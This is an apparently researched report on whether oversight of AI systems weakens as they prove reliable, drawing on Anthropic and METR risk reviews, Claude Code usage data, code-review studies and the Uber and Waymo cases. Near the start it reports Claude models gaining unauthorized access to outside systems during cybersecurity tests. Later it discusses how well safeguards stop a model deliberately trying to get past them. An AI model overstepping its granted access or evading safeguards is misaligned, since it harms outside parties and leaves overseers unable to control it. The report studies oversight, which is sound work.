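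The number of incidents a company counts can depend heavily on which records it searches, as a case at Anthropic shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. It found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident that had gone uncounted since January.

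Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the July scan, but it still depends on how many real cases each stage would have caught.

An organization that cuts its reviews will usually still learn of a crash or a large theft. Small errors and near misses often go unnoticed without a reviewer, so the organization may have to rely on complaints to learn of them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug regulators' guidance on similar evidence, which advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

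### What people learn from success

Most managers judge risk by an impression from experience rather than by calculating an upper limit, and psychologists have studied how well such impressions capture rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between two options. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 units and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing 32 units and otherwise no loss. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 units.

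Half of the students read the odds. The others learned them by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked and watching the outcomes, before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent chose the gamble, compared with 72 percent of the others.

Much of the difference arose because the second group had seen so few outcomes. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or about seven times per option, and an event with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in seven draws almost half the time. They also seem to have given more weight to later draws than to earlier ones. The difference was therefore partly due to unlucky samples and only partly to bad reasoning. Reviewers often have the same bad luck. If one output in a thousand contains a serious error, a reviewer who has read 500 outputs has about a 60 percent chance of never having seen one.

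A near miss shows that a failure is possible, but people can treat it as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to evaluate the manager of a fictional space mission, who had skipped a peer review under time pressure and left a possible design problem uninvestigated. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the flaw destroyed the spacecraft, and in a third the flaw appeared but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at a safe angle to the sun. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who lost the spacecraft, although all three had made the same decisions.

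In a further experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely storm or stop and protect it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. A few safe crossings are a little evidence about the risk, so some change was reasonable. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt less danger after near misses even when they knew the odds.

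The way a near miss is described also affects how careful people are afterward. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. Participants took fewer precautions when they understood an earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, but the effect reversed when the description emphasized how close it had come to happening. An incident log at an AI company could record the same event as "agent attempted to delete customer database, blocked" or as "no customer impact", and the second wording would probably make readers less careful.

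All of these were decisions on paper, but there is some evidence from real operations. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. Airlines have trained investigators and a long tradition of reporting, so an AI team that handles odd outputs between other jobs is unlikely to do better.

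The discussion so far has assumed that the failure rate stays the same while people misjudge it. The organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued that success can also change the rate. *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988) compares several beliefs about what a success means. One is that launches are independent, so a success gives no new information about the next launch. Another is that success makes the next success more likely, because it shows that the organization is competent. A third is that success makes the next one less likely, because people grow careless. Starbuck and Milliken thought that NASA's managers had come to hold the second belief.

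After enough successes, a manager who holds this view will regard safety margins as waste and trim them. Starbuck and Milliken called this fine-tuning. At NASA, it included giving the boosters thinner steel walls, narrower nozzles and higher thrust so the shuttle could carry more. Each change was in effect a poor experiment, because the savings appeared at once while the added risk stayed invisible until something broke.

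Fine-tuning can make the rule of three underestimate risk, as an invented example shows. An AI agent starts with a failure rate of 0.01 percent, and after every 1,000 tasks without a failure, its owner removes a check, which doubles the rate. The agent has about a 22 percent chance of completing 4,000 tasks without a failure. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.075 percent, but the failure rate for the next 1,000 tasks will be 0.16 percent. The limit is too low because it is based on tasks the agent did when it had more checks.

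Starbuck and Milliken's argument shows why earlier successes are poor evidence for trimming a margin. It doesn't show that trimming is usually a mistake, because they were interpreting one disaster whose outcome they knew, and engineers also use fine-tuning to make good products cheaper.

### Safe for another reason

Even a long, well-checked record over unchanged tasks shows only that accidents were rare, not why. The safeguards may have prevented them, or the system may have been unable to do serious harm, in which case the record would have looked the same without safeguards.

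This distinction recurs in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that the developer did not intend, was low. Part of the evidence was experience with earlier models, which suggested that the current ones were unlikely to have severe undiscovered misalignment. Anthropic also argued from its training methods, tests and monitoring. It acknowledged that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken any inference from old models to new ones.

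The company had already become less confident. It had rated this kind of risk "very low" in February, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company raised the rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment, published on October 20. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker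 than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR said the company removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far reveals little about how well the safeguards work. For an accident to happen, a model has to attempt something harmful, be capable of carrying it out, and get past the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, can carry out one attempt in 1,000, and faces safeguards that stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed:

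1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 20 million

At 100,000 tasks a month, that is one accident in about 17 years. Now suppose a new model can carry out half of its attempts, while its behaviour and the safeguards stay the same:

1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 in 40,000

The owner should now expect two or three accidents a month, even though nobody has relaxed a check and the safeguards work as well as they did before. The safeguards had always stopped only half of the dangerous attempts, but there were too few attempts for anyone to notice.

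METR had earlier relied on limited capability in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. It relied instead on later signs that the model couldn't do such work, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, which is itself an argument from a clean record.

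That support has since weakened. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, although it still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

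A developer in this position can no longer assume that a new model is too weak to do harm, and the records of earlier, weaker models can't show that it is safe. The developer needs direct evidence about the safeguards, such as how often they stop a capable model that is deliberately trying to get past them.

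## Do people check AI systems less as the systems prove reliable?

For many AI agents, the main safeguard is the user, who can refuse an action or stop the agent. If users monitor an agent less well because they have found it reliable, which is called automation complacency, that safeguard would weaken even if nobody changed a rule. Coding agents are a good place to look for this because their logs record when users approve actions, refuse them or interrupt the agent.

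### What users of a coding agent do

The best field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on auto-approval to let it act without asking. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

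Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

The auto-approval figures include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also points out that new users start with approval prompts on, so some of the increase may come from people finding the setting they already wanted.

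Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded. Interventions could have fallen because the agent needed less help or because people paid less attention.

Anthropic also analysed about a million single actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications too and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The company suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. All these data come from one developer's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and the Claude Code figures mostly concern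 software, which is easier to test than legal or medical work.

### Weaker supervision or a different kind

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is some evidence for this. However, users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Auto-approval would therefore cause some increase in interruptions even if people watched no more closely than before.

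The reasons users interrupt Claude also don't show whether people check AI systems less as the systems prove reliable, because only some interruptions catch an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

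To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know how many errors the agent made and how many the user missed. The numbers in this example are invented:

| In 1,000 similar tasks | New user | Experienced user, better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by the agent | 20 | 5 |
| Errors the user catches | 16 | 2 |
| Errors the user misses | 4 | 3 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% |

The experienced user catches a much smaller share of the agent's errors but lets slightly fewer through, because the agent has improved. Interruption counts can't distinguish this case from one in which the user still catches 80 percent. To tell them apart, someone other than the user would have to look for errors on comparable tasks, since experienced users may give the agent harder work.

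### Approval rates

People often cite the approval rate for permission prompts as evidence that users no longer read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 93 percent rate for Claude Code as a case of approval fatigue. The figure comes from Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which does not state the sample, period or method. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97 percent, also without explaining how the company had counted.

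A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one will approve 97. Anthropic suspected that users were approving requests reflexively, partly because they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed but only 3 percent of its permission requests. But users can reject a plan for poor design, which has little to do with danger. Users' settings are clearer evidence that many had given up at least part of the check. About 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

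To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

In this experiment, unlike in the usage logs, the researchers knew where the error was. The overall rate was strikingly low, although the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. The decline over the session is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a product change, an automated check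 called auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

### Steady automation and rare targets

Psychologists found similar effects long before AI agents existed. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated system meant to handle engine faults in a simple flight simulation. The automation handled a constant share of the faults for some volunteers, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

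Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability noticed about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 percent for those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed nearly all of these faults. Complacency therefore depended on both constant reliability and having other work to do, conditions that also apply to a developer who answers email while an agent runs.

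Errors also become harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI system improves, but the total number they miss can still fall. At Wolfe's rates, people searching 10,000 images would miss 350 tools if 5,000 were present, and 30 if 100 were present. A more reliable system would then be safer overall, even though reviewers would be about four times as likely to miss each remaining error. The safety gain is smaller if the remaining errors are the most harmful ones.

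### Newer experiments with AI tools

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. Because all the radiologists started with the ten correct suggestions, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

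The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. Participants corrected fewer of the system's errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

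The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

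A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the true decline could be much smaller. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Some of that may be practice, but the improvement suggests that people can supervise better when they learn what they have missed. In ordinary work they often don't learn this, because a silent defect may not surface for months.

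### Shortcuts developers take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, conducted in July and August 2025, about how they supervise agents at work. Most had programmed for many years, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of supervision: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result.

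The developers rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. But these developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was less to watch.

When reviewing results, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
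- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could read in full. They also found that some developers read every line when the code had to fit into a larger system. But the shortcuts work only under certain conditions, such as when the tests cover what matters. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were designed to pass the checks, so anyone who relied on those checks would have missed all of them.

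Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default. Yet 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If these self-reports are accurate, many people save their attention for the actions that could do the most damage, which is reasonable. However, people may not notice their own lapses. The testers who approved Anthropic's dangerous command were looking at the kind of request that most respondents said they would check.

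Some lapses end in harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had auto-approved the action. The reports exclude sessions in which auto-approval did no harm, so they can't show how risky the setting is.

### Code review over several months

Most of the experiments lasted about an hour, whereas drift takes months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for up to seven months in 2025 as they reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. The number of comments per review fell by 22 percent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of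 human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, overload and habit. They favour habit, arguing that reviewers with justified trust should approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. That argument is weak, because a reviewer with good reason to expect fewer errors also has good reason to look less, and better code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the change would be rational if the agents had improved.

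Other records of code review give mixed results. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that public projects merged without review fell steadily over the period studied. Projects that skipped reviews did so far more often for new tests (69 percent) than for bug fixes (25 percent), which suggests they were judging the risk. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells developer analytics, in which organizations merged 31.3 percent more pull requests without any review in their periods of highest AI use than in those of lowest use. The increase may be partly due to a larger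 total number of pull requests. Together, these sources don't show a general decline in checking, and those that do find a decline don't show whether reviewers missed more errors.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

The explanations so far concern attention, which a person can recover after a break or a scare. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents also weakens the abilities needed to do it.

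In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but leave them the rare cases that need those skills most. Mitchell and colleagues build on her argument. They think AI agents make the problem worse, because users have to judge a long series of fast, opaque steps while pursuing their own goals. Users tire, approve more readily and practise the underlying work less. If developers then train new models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output that discourages scrutiny even more.

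This position paper reviews research on automation bias, reduced critical thinking and loss of skill, along with interviews and personal accounts from developers. It includes no original experiment and describes the training loop only as a potential one. Its claim that current agents already contribute to the decline of oversight is an interpretation of the research it reviews.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without significantly improving their efficiency on average. The experiments tested whether people acquired new skills, not whether they lost existing ones. Either problem could make people worse at checking AI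 systems, since the more skilled programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved more of the silent defects.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that experts can lose a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

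Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is stronger. The improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* shows that people can adapt somewhat within an hour, at least when they receive prompt and accurate feedback.

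### From individuals to organizations

A developer who stops reading approval prompts may be complacent even if the employer's practices haven't drifted. Normalization of deviance requires an earlier standard to deviate from, and usage logs don't record one. A session with full auto-approval might break a company's rules, follow them, or take place where no rule exists. Anthropic notes that an agent that seems to act alone may have a human reviewer later in the process, but Anthropic's data can't show whether the customer has since moved that reviewer to another job.

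*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the organizational level, with records of 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company roughly reached it in April 2026. Each reviewer's load also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

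Workload could explain this without complacency, since reviewers had twice as much to read, which is the kind of production pressure that Rasmussen's model describes. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of later fixes both stayed flat, so reviewing less may have done the company little harm. However, both measures miss faults that nobody found. The records also show what reviewers did, but not whether their managers had agreed to it or what the team had come to regard as a proper review.

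Statements by insiders give some idea of shared norms. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam thought that researchers in general were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of models' work. This is one person's impression. Establishing that the norm had changed would require interviews across a team, along with the team's old and new review rules.

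On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so the automated check replaced the permission prompt unless users had chosen otherwise. Anthropic announced this change of standard and published tests comparing the new check with the old one. The shuttle's reviewers made no such comparison with the original design. But the change also removes the February study's baseline, because new users no longer start by approving each action. A repeat of the study could therefore find little change with experience even though people approve far fewer actions than before.

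## How did checks weaken in automated driving and weapons systems?

Usage logs record what people did with a check, but seldom why an organization kept or dropped it. Accident investigators can learn more about the reasons because they can obtain internal records and interview staff. Their work on self-driving cars and air defence makes it possible to apply the four-part test for normalization of deviance, which requires an earlier standard, repeated departures from it, no immediate harm, and a changed judgement of what is acceptable.

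### Uber's test cars in Tempe

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group put two people in each of its self-driving test cars. The operator sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over. An "event tagger" sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. Company rules told the operator to keep both hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. Using a phone while operating the car was a "critical" infraction, and the penalty was dismissal. A camera faced the operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes these rules.

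In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs in its test cars into one. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made tagging simpler, and it told the NTSB that merging the jobs let it run more cars, which is a case of production pressure. The main text of the NTSB's report does not mention good results as a reason. Only Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, gave that reason. He wrote in a separate statement that Uber dropped the observer "since everything was going so well" and tagging had become easier, but he cited no company document.

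The tagger's position was probably easier to cut because the job was officially to collect data, so an easier way to collect it made the second person look unnecessary. The NTSB considered the tagger a layer of safety as well, because a second person might notice a hazard and would remind the operator to pay attention. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety management, so no specialist was responsible for assessing how removing the tagger would affect safety.

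The cars were Volvos, and another safeguard, their factory system for collision warnings and automatic braking, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency. If it could no longer prevent a crash by then, it slowed the car only gradually. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber had ever tested with the Volvo system on, so this looks like a gap in the original design rather than a check that weakened over time.

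Uber had some warnings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a car. The true number of violations was probably higher, because supervisors rarely watched the camera footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Operators also regularly met people crossing the road away from crosswalks. Uber used motorized dummies to train operators for this, but its software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross there.

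The accident record was less alarming. The test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The fleet had also covered the route where the fatal crash later happened about 50,000 times. Even if every trip was a full 11.2-mile loop, that is only 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death is compatible with a rate of up to one death per 190,000 miles or so, whereas the rate for American traffic as a whole is roughly one per 85 million. Trips with two people in the car were also weak evidence of how safe it would be with one.

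On the night of March 18, 2018, about five months after the change, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the operator had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, waited for the built-in one-second delay, then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The operator looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

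The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to act. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its own braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

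When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back and made watching the road an explicit part of that person's job. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away. Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which showed that the technical obstacle to keeping that safeguard had been solvable.

The staffing change meets the first condition of the test because the earlier protocol required two people. It also did no serious harm for months. But Uber made the change openly, in a single decision, and after that a car with one operator no longer departed from the protocol. There was no series of reviews, like those for the shuttle's O-rings, in which people looked at a warning and accepted a little more each time. The case therefore fails the second condition, and Landsberg's remark is the only evidence for the fourth.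 Rasmussen's model fits the case better, since Uber wanted more cars on the road and the work moved towards a safety boundary that nobody was measuring.

The phone rule comes closer to normalization of deviance. Operators repeatedly broke a written standard, apparently without harm, and Uber was sometimes more lenient than its own rules. But the company still treated phone use as a violation up to the crash. If operators had come to see phone use as normal, that would be practical drift in Snook's sense, but the NTSB didn't establish how many did. Uber also kept no record of how often supervisors checked the footage, so no one can tell whether they had once watched more of it.

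### Waymo and the school buses

Alphabet's Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It has a strong overall safety record. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But its cars have repeatedly broken the rule that drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out.

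Waymo did not relax this rule. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes the cause. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on August 20, 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

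Waymo's own monitoring found its first known case of a car driving around a stopped school bus, from September 22. A news report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The regulator noted that Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week and thought similar earlier incidents were very likely. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company had updated every affected car by November 17. On December 2, its safety board reviewed evidence including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

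School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. By late November the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and had asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), in which Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo about the request. In one violation, the car passed "while the student was still in the road", according to the district's letter as quoted by NPR (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the district was still asking Waymo in January to stay off the roads at those hours.

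According to the same article, Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, Waymo's explanation can't account for them.

The violations continued after the fix. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some basis. But the car had stopped correctly until a person overruled it, which is a different failure from the one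 the recall addressed.

The NTSB opened its investigation that month, after the district had counted about two dozen incidents. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The agency later added a March 25 incident to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

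Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on November 9 that NHTSA had opened a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate and why incidents continued. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix may still have reduced the number of violations per week. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so a lower weekly rate over a longer period afterwards could still account for most of the incidents.

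Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and then issue one. A drop in citations, like a drop in problems found by reviewers who read fewer outputs, shows improvement only if people are checking as carefully as before.

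Waymo's high mileage doesn't show that its violations around stopped school buses are rare either. Its 12 reported citations fell between September 25 and November 14, when its cars drove roughly 14 million miles. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles did not involve a stopped school bus. The useful figure is violations per encounter, and the recall report doesn't give the number of encounters.

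Waymo clearly meets the first three conditions of the test, since there is a legal standard, the cars broke it repeatedly, and no collision followed. It fails the fourth because the company called the behaviour a defect, rushed out a fix and recalled the software, and regulators grew stricter as the incidents accumulated. The case for the fourth condition would be stronger if Waymo had replaced "stop every time" with "pass less often than people do" as its standard. Its safety board considered the human rate but still decided on a recall.

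The outside counts made it harder for the standard to shift unnoticed. Austin's school district had its own cameras on its buses and no stake in Waymo's expansion, and two federal agencies could demand explanations. Most AI deployments have no comparable outside monitoring. Close attention has not yet produced a complete remedy, and other faults continue to appear. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles on November 30 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

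### Patriot missiles in Iraq

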